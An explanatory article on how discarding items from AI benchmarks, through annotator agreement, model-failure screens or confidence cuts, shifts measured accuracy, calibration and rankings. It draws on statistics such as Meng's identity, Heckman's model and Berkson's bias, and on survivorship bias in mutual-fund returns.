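# How filtering evaluation data distorts measured AI reliability

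## What an evaluation set stands for and why items are removed from it

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system a fixed set of tasks, score its output and report a summary number. Evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are usually benchmarks, which are collections of questions with reference answers that anyone can run on any model. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to judge how it will perform in practice. The builders of a benchmark nearly always start with a larger pool of questions that they wrote or collected, then discard many of them, often most, before computing any score. Any rule or habit that removes items is a filter, and a filter can raise or lower the score without any change in the model.

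### From candidate items to a score

SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, went through the usual stages. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had annotators write each question with its answer and a link to a supporting web page. The annotator saw four answers from OpenAI's own models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. The team dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second annotator thought the answer disputable or likely to change. After further checks, 4,326 questions remained, each with a ground truth, the answer used for scoring. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

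One SimpleQA question tests whether a model can recall that the reality series *To Serve and Protect* had its US debut on KVOS-TV. Hardly anyone needs to know that, but the SimpleQA score matters because people read it as an estimate for a target population, which is all the cases about which the evaluation should support a conclusion, such as every factual question that users will put to the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this reading explicit. If the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", their average score estimates the average over that population, and standard formulas give the margin of error. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is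 performance on the wider universe of similar questions and can differ from benchmark accuracy.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, while 46.2% picked at least some items by a rule and 27.0% included data that was easy to get. It gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen to suit hand arithmetic, so a score on it is a poor guide to performance on problems with larger numbers. Miller's margin of error does not correct for this, because it shrinks as the number of questions grows, whether or not the questions were drawn at random.

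Official guidance mostly covers the steps after a benchmark's items have been filtered. The draft practices in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* begin with choosing a benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the joint advice of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to consider a benchmark's coverage but does not explain how to build one. An evaluator who uses a public benchmark therefore inherits whatever filtering its creators applied.

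### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of items that the system gets right. If Y is 1 for an item it gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong, accuracy is the average of Y. Many evaluations also have the system state its confidence C in each answer, from 0 to 1. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. A well-calibrated system is right on about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence.

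Checking this takes several answers at the same confidence, and exact ties may be too rare, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took over from work of 2015 and used as its main measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

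$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. An invented example with 100 answers:

| Mean stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1.0 |
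| 35% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 5 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 10 points, and accuracy is 61%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that without the weights, a bin with three answers would count as much as a bin with three hundred. But the weights depend on which items the evaluator kept. If a filter discards half of the 95% bin at random, accuracy falls to 56% and the expected calibration error falls to 8.8 points. This makes the model look less accurate but better calibrated, even though its answers are the same.

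A well-calibrated model can also be wrong all the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model whose answers are all false has zero calibration error if it gives each one 0% confidence, while a model that is always right at 0% confidence has the worst possible error. The Brier score combines calibration and correctness. It is the average of (C − Y)² over all answers, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always states 50% gets 0.25. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometry and stated its chance of resolving each one. On a set of 87 problems, the average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had stated 50% every time. Still, a random success had a higher stated chance than a random failure about 71% of the time,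 so the stated chances carried some information.

A system may also abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of items it answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of factuality benchmarks from Google DeepMind, reports accuracy both over all questions and over attempted ones. On its closed-book questions, GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the time. It was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted and 16.0% of all questions. GPT-5.1 declined far less often and was right on 48.7% of attempted questions and 43.2% of all questions. Accuracy on attempted questions puts GPT-5 mini slightly ahead because it leaves out the questions a model declined, which in effect lets the model filter its own test. Whether that is unfair depends on how much a non-answer harms the user.

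### One thousand questions and four screens

Suppose a company collects 1,000 questions that people typed into its assistant, and wants to know how often the assistant answers its users correctly. It runs the questions through four screens, in this order (all figures invented):

| Screen: keep the question if... | Typical question removed | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has a known answer | Will mortgage rates fall next year? | 200 | 800 |
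| annotators agree on the answer | How long should I rest a sprained ankle? | 200 | 600 |
| an earlier model answered it wrongly | What is the capital of Australia? | 360 | 240 |
| a program can grade the answer | Why does my bread collapse in the oven? | 60 | 180 |

The retention rate, written π, is 18%. The company can now measure performance only on settled, short-answer questions that an earlier model got wrong, which is far from what it set out to learn. The effect is clearest for the earlier model. It correctly answered 360 of the 600 questions that reached the third screen, or 60%, but its recorded score on the 240 that passed is zero.

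The FACTS builders applied much the same screens to real questions. They began with questions in which many users had shown interest and preferred the less frequent topics among them. They then kept a question only if Wikipedia supported the answer, five open models all failed to give it, three annotators had verified it, and it was a short, unambiguous fact. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, was even more selective. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. About 13,000 questions that the screening models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers, and the final set has 2,500. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores on it are "partially by design".

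Some filtering removes items for reasons other than difficulty. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a benchmark of actuarial work, cut more than 100,000 raw questions to 12,050. It dropped about 40% of the pool for being over five years old, 35% for being repetitive, and only about 5% for having incomplete answers. The size of any bias depends on how the dropped items differ from the kept ones, so a low retention rate alone is a poor guide to it.

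### Why evaluators filter at all

Wrong labels are the best reason. If the reference answer is false, a correct response counts as an error, and no model can earn full marks. Even after all of SimpleQA's checks, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of its questions to a third annotator and concluded that around 3% of the benchmark was still faulty. Errors can be much more costly in harder material. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected items in Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. (That work repaired many items where others would have deleted them, and deletion after models have answered brings troubles of its own.)

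A faulty item can look just like a hard one. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, tested four models on 2,200 candidate questions and found 147 that all four missed. The paper notes that such items may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and that sorting them required manual review.

Vague questions are a related case. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. A grader with one reference answer will mark one of them wrong more or less arbitrarily. The annotator can often fix the question by making it more specific ("in which city"), but it may then no longer resemble what a user would type.

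Cost is another reason to remove items. Humanity's Last Exam offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract good questions, and experts with graduate degrees had to read those that passed the model screen. Without the screen, they would have had to read several times as many. Grading is also expensive, so builders prefer answers that a program can check. The International Network warns that automation creates pressure to favor whatever machines can readily score, and recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample.

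The case from statistical noise is more mixed. For right-or-wrong items, Miller gives the standard error of an accuracy score s on n questions as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

Cutting items makes a score noisier. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way with the company's 1,000 questions and about 7 points with its 180. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating these margins, a two-point gap between models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items. But some items add almost no information. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and a model that fails one will probably fail most of them. Counting them as 119 independent tests makes the score look more precise than it is.

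Questions that every model answers correctly don't help rank models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers what teachers of early reading need to know, found 217 such items among its 377 English ones. Cutting the set to 140 items did not change the order of the models. But removing items that every model gets right lowers the scores. A model that gets half of the other 160 items right has an accuracy of 79% on the full pool and 50% on those 160. The cut therefore saves effort without visibly affecting the choice between models, but it seriously distorts estimates of how often a model errs.

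Several of these motives usually operate at once, and their effects can cancel. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after every step. The score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, was 55.1% at the start and 55.6% at the end, but it changed more in between. It rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as the team removed questions with conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers. It fell again when the team kept only the 1,000 hardest questions, to leave room for future models to improve. Accuracy has since risen quickly, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025). The team also removed 809 questions because the publishers of their source pages restrict how AI companies use their sites, a legitimate reason unrelated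 to the quality of the questions.

Some benchmark builders decide not to filter. An automated audit of *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, flagged 1,601 questions, nearly half the set. The team kept them, arguing that removing them would have biased the remaining questions towards whatever a panel of language models did not know.

### Leaked questions and badly worded prompts

Two other faults distort scores and are easy to confuse with filtering. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, so that the model reproduces answers it has already seen and scores higher than it would on fresh questions. And the wording of a prompt can mislead it: language models are sensitive to small changes of phrasing, so a clumsy instruction may depress results across the whole test. Both faults concern how the model responds to the items it faces. They would still be there if the company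 had kept all 1,000 of its questions. The effect of a filter would still be there with perfect prompts and no leakage, because it comes from which items count. The remedies differ accordingly. Private test questions protect against leakage, and trying out prompts on separate items protects against bad wording, but neither brings back a dropped question. (Deleting leaked items is itself a filter, so the problems do meet in practice.)

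The company's 180 remaining questions may have none of these faults, and the results may show exactly how the assistant handles those questions, but users will still ask the other 820 kinds too. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that favours grammar items on which models had failed, had the same gap and also tested its models on 541 validated items that it had left out. Few evaluations include such a check. Without one, readers have to judge from the filter alone whether a score on the kept items also holds for the dropped ones and, if not, whether it is too high or too low and by how much.

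## When dropping items biases a score, and by how much

A filter changes measured accuracy only if the system does better or worse on the dropped items than on the kept ones. The size of the change is that difference in accuracy multiplied by the share of items dropped.

### The basic identity

As before, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let S be 1 for an item the filter keeps and 0 for one it drops, so that the retention rate π is the average of S. Accuracy on the kept items is the share of all items that are both kept and right, divided by the share kept. In symbols this is E[SY]/π, where E stands for the average over all items. Subtract the accuracy on all items, E[Y], and the result is

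$$\text{acc}_{\text{kept}} - \text{acc}_{\text{all}} = \frac{E[SY] - \pi E[Y]}{\pi} = \frac{\text{Cov}(S,Y)}{\pi}$$

The numerator is the covariance between S and Y. It is positive if the filter tends to keep items the system gets right, negative if it tends to keep items the system gets wrong, and zero if keeping and correctness are unrelated.

Accuracy on all items is also a weighted average of the accuracies on kept and dropped items, with weights π and 1 − π. Putting that average into the left-hand side gives a second form, which is easier to use:

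$$\text{acc}_{\text{kept}} - \text{acc}_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,(\text{acc}_{\text{kept}} - \text{acc}_{\text{dropped}})$$

Both forms are exact, and neither assumes anything about how the filter works.

In an invented set of 1,000 questions, annotators agree on the answers to 600 and dispute the other 400. A system gets 90% of the agreed questions right and 60% of the disputed ones, so its accuracy on all 1,000 is 78%. An evaluator who keeps only the agreed questions reports 90%, which is 12 points too high. The size of the error is the share of questions dropped (40%) times the accuracy gap between kept and dropped questions (30 points). The same formula explains why the company's third screen lowered the earlier model's score from 60% to zero. That screen dropped 60% of the questions, and the gap was 100 points because the model got every dropped question right and every kept question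 wrong.

Here is the error, in percentage points, for some other combinations:

| Retention rate | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 18% | 4.1 | 16.4 | 41 |

Accuracy on the kept and dropped items can differ by at most 100 points, so the error cannot exceed the share of items dropped. A filter that removes 1% of items can move the score by at most one point. A filter that removes most of the pool can cause a much larger error, and the size of that error depends on the accuracy on the dropped items, which usually nobody has measured.

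The formula gives the size of the change in the score, but not whether that change is a bias. Dropping questions with false reference answers, for instance, makes the score more accurate.

### Why a larger sample does not remove the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the identity with a correlation in place of the covariance. For accuracy it reads

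$$\text{acc}_{\text{kept}} - \text{acc}_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between being kept and being right, and σ is the standard deviation of Y, which equals √(a(1 − a)) when overall accuracy is a. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. In the example with 600 agreed questions, the factors are 0.355, 0.816 and 0.414, and their product is again 0.12.

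In this formula, the amount of data matters only through the share of the population that the sample covers. If the evaluator collects 100,000 questions instead of 1,000 and applies the same filter, the score will still be about 12 points too high, at 90% instead of 78%. But the usual 95% margin of error will shrink from 2.4 points either way to 0.24. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong figure the Big Data Paradox.

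Random sampling avoids the problem by making ρ tiny. In a simple random sample from a population of N items, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), so the correlation shrinks as the population grows. Under a filter, ρ generally stays about the same. The error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is ρ√(N − 1), so under a filter this ratio grows with the population.

Meng also expresses the error as an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error. It is at most about π/(1 − π) divided by ρ². For the 600 agreed questions it is about 12, so a dozen questions drawn at random from the 1,000 would estimate the system's accuracy about as well as all 600 that passed the filter. Much weaker correlations do harm in large populations. With ρ at 0.05, a dataset that covers half the population is equivalent to at most 400 random draws,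 even if that half is 115 million American voters. Data from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they preferred Donald Trump. With that ρ, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are equivalent to a random sample of about 400.

According to the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a sample covering 99% of the population has almost no error, but even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a big sample that covers less.

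Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which users rated every response from 1 to 100. They made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then calculated averages as if the samples were random. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation was only 0.029 in size. With larger samples, the bias remained and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

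For right-or-wrong outcomes, the largest possible correlation can be low, so a correlation of 0.029 or 0.05 may not be negligible. If a system is right half the time and a filter keeps 1% of items, the maximum in size is about 0.1 by Meng's bounds, and the filter reaches it only by keeping only right answers or only wrong ones. No one can estimate ρ from the kept items alone, because S equals 1 for all of them. Meng could calculate it for 2016 only because the election had shown how people voted. The equivalent for a benchmark is to run the system on some of the dropped items.

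*Big data, big problems* (2021) criticizes this framework because ρ can rise without any change in how people enter a survey, and because the formula leaves out every kind of error except selection. The first problem also applies when an evaluator compares ρ across two models. Even if the filter is identical for both, ρ can differ because the models fail on different items.

### Three kinds of missing data

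Without results for the dropped items, evaluators have to judge the bias by considering why those items are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that removed data, and statisticians still use the classes of missing data that grew out of that work.

Data are missing completely at random if every item had the same chance of being lost. This happens in an evaluation when a server times out or a rate limit cuts off some requests regardless of their content. The kept items are then a random sample, and the only effect is a wider margin of error. Safety refusals probably don't belong in this class for most models, since whether a model refuses depends on what the question is about, although *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) includes them along with slow connections and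 rate limits.

Data are missing at random if the chance of losing an item depends only on recorded information. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are short and half are long, and a system gets 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones right, or 75% overall. To save money, the evaluator grades every short answer but only 100 long ones, chosen at random. The raw average over the 600 graded answers is 85%. Since the evaluator knows the length of every question, weighting each graded long answer five times as heavily as each short one corrects the estimate to 75%.

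Now suppose that graders skip the long answers they find hard to verify, which are mostly wrong. Of the 100 long answers they grade, 80 are right. The raw average is 88%, and weighting by length lowers it only to 85%, still 10 points too high. These data are missing not at random, because even among questions of the same length, the chance that an answer goes ungraded depends on whether it is right. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* simulates this kind of missing data by hiding incorrect responses.

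The evaluator could not tell from the 600 grades which of these two situations applies. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025), which deals with test sets that lack some of their labels, says that the class is difficult to establish without access to the process that generated the data. Benchmark builders have an advantage over most people with missing data because they designed that process. If they write down their rules and keep the dropped items, others can often work out which class applies. For example, the rule "drop questions over 200 words" uses only recorded information, while "drop questions that reviewers found unconvincing" probably depends on information that was not recorded.

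### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman gave a formula for the bias when unrecorded factors affect both selection and outcome, in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). The standard application is wages, which researchers observe only for people who have a job. The model has two equations. One adds up recorded features of an item, such as its topic and length, plus an unrecorded influence u, and the filter keeps the item if the total is above zero. The other predicts the system's score on the item from recorded features plus an unrecorded influence ε. If u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the average score on kept items with given features is

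$$E[\text{score} \mid \text{features, kept}] = \mu + r\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Here μ is the average score over all items with those features, kept or not, σ is the standard deviation of ε, and z is the recorded part of the selection equation. The height of the standard normal curve at z is φ, and the area under the curve to the left of z is Φ, which equals the chance that the filter keeps an item with those features. The last term is the bias. An analyst who fits an ordinary regression to the kept items leaves that term out, which is the specification error in the paper's title.

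Reviewers may pass questions partly for being clearly written, when nobody records clarity and models answer clear questions better. If scores run from 0 to 100, σ is 20 points and r is 0.3, passing 95% of questions makes the average score on those that remain about 0.7 points too high. The error grows to about 3.9 points if reviewers pass 60% and 8.7 points if they pass 18%. A moderate link between clarity and success therefore has little effect on the average unless reviewers drop many questions.

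Heckman proposed a two-step correction. The analyst first uses kept and dropped items together to estimate how recorded features affect an item's chance of being kept, then adds the estimated ratio φ/Φ to the regression for the scores. The method depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. It also works best if something influences whether an item is kept without influencing the score, such as which reviewer happened to read the question, but benchmark builders rarely publish such details.

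### Berkson's effect

Filters can also create relationships that do not exist in the full pool. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains the classic case, which Berkson described in 1946. Studying only hospital patients distorts the links between diseases, because diseases affect who is in hospital. If either of two diseases can put someone there, a patient without one is more likely to have the other, since something must have led to the admission. The two diseases can then look negatively related among patients even if they are unrelated in the general population.

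*Observations by a statistical watchdog* recounts a dispute of this kind. A well-known professor had concluded from autopsies that people with arteriosclerosis were less likely to have cancer. Two critics used a simple numerical example to show that, even if the diseases were unrelated among the living, the pattern could arise because they carry different risks of death.

Epidemiologists call a variable a collider if two other variables both affect it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two variables both affect who is included in a sample, analyzing only that sample conditions on a collider. Benchmarks can have the same problem. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives a curated benchmark dataset as an example of selection that depends on both the images and their labels.

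Filtering questions by model answers can make unrelated errors look strongly related. Suppose two models each get 80% of 1,000 questions right, and their errors are unrelated. A benchmark builder keeps a question only if at least one of the two got it wrong, much as SimpleQA's builders required at least one wrong answer out of four. That removes the 640 questions that both got right and leaves 360. Among these, model B is wrong on all 160 that model A gets right, and right on 80% of the 200 that model A gets wrong. Anyone who studied only these 360 questions would conclude that the models have opposite strengths and would make an excellent pair, even though in the full pool model B is right 80% of the time whether or not model A is.

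### When calibration stays the same

A filter can change accuracy and leave calibration alone, or barely move accuracy and ruin calibration. To see why, plot accuracy against stated confidence. This calibration curve shows, for every confidence level c, the share of answers at that level that are right. The covariance identity applies at each level separately:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}c,\,S{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}c) = \frac{\text{Cov}(S,Y \mid C{=}c)}{\pi(c)}$$

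where π(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that the filter keeps. The curve stays the same if the covariance is zero at every level, which for right-or-wrong outcomes means that S is independent of Y given C. In plain terms, among answers with the same stated confidence, the filter must be no more likely to keep the right ones than the wrong ones.

*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this condition for scores that start out calibrated and gives a small example where it fails. A system assigns each of 1,000 candidates a probability of about 10%, and 100 of them turn out positive, so the system is well calibrated. A filter with additional information keeps 200 candidates, of which 40 are positive. The true rate among those 200 is 20%, twice the stated probability.

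Somani and colleagues also measured the failure in Microsoft's advertising business, where a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. Reviewers label ads whether or not the ads are shown to users. Before filtering, the expected calibration error was 1.6 points in one region and 1.9 in another. Among the ads that passed the filters, it was 7.8 and 8.1 points, although the model had not changed. They split the average error after filtering into three parts, which were the error present before filtering, the error due to a changed mix of high and low scores, and the error due to changes among ads with similar scores. The third part accounted for nearly all of it.

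Simulations on two public datasets, one from online advertising and one from video recommendation, kept 10% of the records and varied what information the filter could use. On the advertising data, a filter that used information the score lacked moved the average gap between outcome and score by about 7 points, up or down depending on which records it favored. When the score had the same information, the shift was under a point. On the video data, even a filter with extra information moved the gap by less than a point, and favoring opposite ends of the range moved it in the same direction. A filter's use of extra information is therefore a warning sign, but the size and direction of the bias have to be measured.

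Annotator agreement is extra information of this kind, since a model states its confidence without knowing how annotators will vote. In the example of 600 agreed and 400 contested questions, let the system's average confidence be 88% on the agreed questions and 85% on the contested ones:

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed (kept) | 600 | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
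| Contested (dropped) | 400 | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 86.8% | +8.8 points |

The system looks slightly underconfident on the kept questions but is overconfident by 8.8 points over all questions. An engineer who trusted the kept set might therefore adjust the system to sound more certain. The filter raises accuracy by 12 points but mean confidence by only 1.2, because the system is nearly as confident on contested questions as on agreed ones. Averages alone cannot prove that the calibration curve has changed, but a 3-point difference in confidence between agreed and contested questions is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference in accuracy. It is far more likely that answers given with the same confidence are right more often when annotators agree. The expected calibration error is never smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so on the full set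 it is at least 8.8 points however the evaluator draws the bins.

Which of the two figures is right depends on the target population. If the system will only ever face questions with settled answers, the filtered figure of 2 points of underconfidence is correct. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, point out that calibration is always relative to a particular distribution of cases, and that one set of predictions usually cannot be calibrated on several. In their example, two ads have click rates of 70% and 10%, but the system cannot tell them apart. If both appear, the observed rate is 40%. If the system lowers its prediction to 40%, only the first ad clears the threshold for display, and the observed rate is 70%. Raising the prediction to 70% brings back the second ad, which returns the observed rate to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

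### Filtering on confidence alone

If an evaluator keeps only answers above some confidence level and uses no other information, the condition holds automatically. Within the kept range, the calibration curve is exactly what it was. The summary numbers that evaluators usually report can still move a good deal. Here are the 100 invented answers from the previous section, in the same five confidence bins:

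| Answers kept | Number | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 61% | 10.0 points | 72% |
| Bins at 55% and above | 80 | 69% | 11.3 points | 65% |
| Bins at 55% and below | 40 | 40% | 5.0 points | 63% |

The last column, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, so 50% is no better than guessing. All three rows describe the same system with the same calibration curve, but both cuts lower the AUROC because they remove the easy comparisons between very confident and very doubtful answers. The expected calibration error rises under one cut and halves under the other, since this system's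 worst overconfidence is at the top of the range.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) argues from a simulation that this dependence on the mix of items is a flaw in the measure. The simulated model correctly states 50% for cases in the middle of the range, but for other cases it states 92% when the true probability is 62%. The model therefore looks far better calibrated on a test set full of middle-range cases than on one full of extreme cases. The paper proposes an alternative measure that is less sensitive to the mix.

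Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated filters on a perfectly calibrated medical model that predicts whether a patient has some condition. On all 10,000 simulated patients, the model had an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC, which measures how well it separates patients with the condition from those without, of 0.84. When the filter favored patients whose predicted probability was near 50%, AUROC fell to 0.68 and accuracy to 63%. When it favored patients with clear-cut predictions, AUROC rose to 0.91 and accuracy to 85%. Neither filter changed the calibration curve.

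They then made the filter depend on the outcome itself, so that patients with the condition were twice as likely to stay in the data as those without, or the reverse. The AUROC stayed at 0.84, but the model appeared to underestimate risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second. Similarly, an evaluator who randomly drops half the wrong answers makes a system look less confident than it should be at every confidence level, but doesn't change its measured ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. An accurate AUROC on filtered data therefore doesn't show that the calibration curve is accurate, or vice versa.

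### When the ranking of systems survives

Many people who read benchmark scores only want to know which system is better. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes stable rankings as a weaker requirement than stable scores, and a filter may well preserve rankings. For example, a filter that lowers every system's accuracy by 20 points makes the scores wrong but doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose system A leads system B on the kept items. Because the overall score is a weighted average of the scores on kept and dropped items, A also leads on all items unless B's lead on the dropped items is more than π/(1 − π) times A's lead on the kept ones, where π is the share of items kept. For example, suppose a filter keeps 600 agreed questions out of 1,000 and drops the 400 contested ones. A scores 90% on the agreed questions and 60% on the contested ones, while B scores 86% and 70%. A leads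 by 4 points on the kept questions, so B needs a lead of more than 6 points on the dropped ones to be ahead overall. B's lead there is 10 points, which puts it ahead on the full set by 79.6% to 78%. If the filter had kept only 18% of the questions, a lead of about 0.9 points on the dropped ones would have been enough. A ranking on the kept items is therefore most likely to hold for all items when the filter keeps most of them, when the leader is well ahead, or when there is good reason to think that the same items are hard for both systems.

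*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes an encouraging result from image recognition. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard benchmarks, and tried to follow the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed from the old ones in some way. But the models stayed in the same order, and their new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones.

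Rankings have been less stable in other fields. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranked models that read video from swallowed capsule cameras. The ranking on one dataset carried over well to a second dataset but only weakly to a third, and a hospital could not have determined from the first dataset which of the other two its own data resembled. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reran cybersecurity benchmarks for language models under a standard procedure, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Some of this movement came from how each benchmark extracted answers and which responses it counted in the denominator, which amounts to filtering responses. The new procedure also changed the prompts, so filtering explains only some of the movement.

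Some researchers try to save money by testing models on a small set of questions, chosen to best predict earlier models' scores on the full benchmark. Kawano and colleagues report that none of these methods consistently beats a random subset when the new model is more accurate than the models used to choose the questions. They also report that reliably ranking two models of similar accuracy takes so many questions that a random sample does about as well.

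## What survivorship did to fund returns and to clinical trials

Funds that lose money tend to close, and patients who stop taking their pills tend to do worse than those who continue. An analyst who studies only the open funds or only the patients who continued is therefore filtering the data, often unintentionally. Researchers in finance and medicine have traced many of the missing cases, so they can say how much error several of these filters caused.

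### How closed funds vanish from the record

Managers often merge a poorly performing mutual fund into a more successful one, or liquidate it by selling its holdings and returning the cash to investors. McDonald (2004) explained in a Wall Street Journal article, *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns*, that when this happened, the databases generally used by fund companies and the media erased the fund's track record. A ten-year average from such a database leaves out every fund that closed during the decade, even for the years when it was open and losing money.

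For *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues collected data on all the diversified US share funds they could find from 1962 to 1995, 2,071 in total. By the end of 1995, 725 had closed, including 417 that merged and 258 that were liquidated. The surviving funds had beaten the average fund of their type by 0.10 percentage points a month, while the closed ones had trailed it by 0.26. By the formula in the previous section, counting only the survivors overstates the average monthly return by the 0.36-point gap times the 35% of funds that closed, or 0.13 points, which matches the paper's figure.

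That calculation gives every fund equal weight, however briefly it existed. When they averaged year by year instead, the overstatement depended on how many years the data covered:

| Years of data | Overstatement of yearly return (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 34 | 1.06 |

A longer record therefore made the error worse. Funds seldom close after a single bad year, so a return from ten years ago counted towards several later decisions about whether to keep the fund open, while last year's return has counted towards only one. Each decision removed some of the funds with bad returns. Carhart and colleagues checked this reasoning with a simulated industry that lost about 3.5% of its funds a year. When funds closed based on one year's results, the overstatement was 0.40 points whether the data covered one year or thirty. When they closed based on five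 years' results, it was 0.20 points with one year of data and 0.66 with thirty.

Survivorship also distorts comparisons between types of fund. Aggressive growth funds disappeared at 4.5% a year and long-term growth funds at 2.9%, so a database that includes only surviving funds tends to overstate returns more for the riskier type.

### Following every fund from a starting date

Finance researchers corrected for survivorship bias by including the funds that had disappeared. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) started with a list of funds that existed at the end of 1976 and tracked them all. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. They measured performance by alpha, the yearly return left after adjusting for the risks a fund took. Of 188 share funds with at least $15 million in assets, 42 had merged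 into others by the end of 1993. The average alpha was −0.13% for survivors and −2.88% for the rest.

Weighting those two figures by the number of funds puts the true average at about −0.74%, so survivors alone make the industry look 0.61 points better than it was. The 1996 estimate of the bias was higher, at 0.906 points, and estimates for different periods ran from 0.4 to 1 point. Even the low end is large, because a typical fund trails its benchmark by only around 0.7% a year. A bias of one point can make an industry with negative risk-adjusted returns appear to have positive ones. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, published by the fund company Dimensional, reports a similar gap for US share funds from 1991 to 2020, with a median alpha of −0.84% for survivors and −1.44% for all funds.

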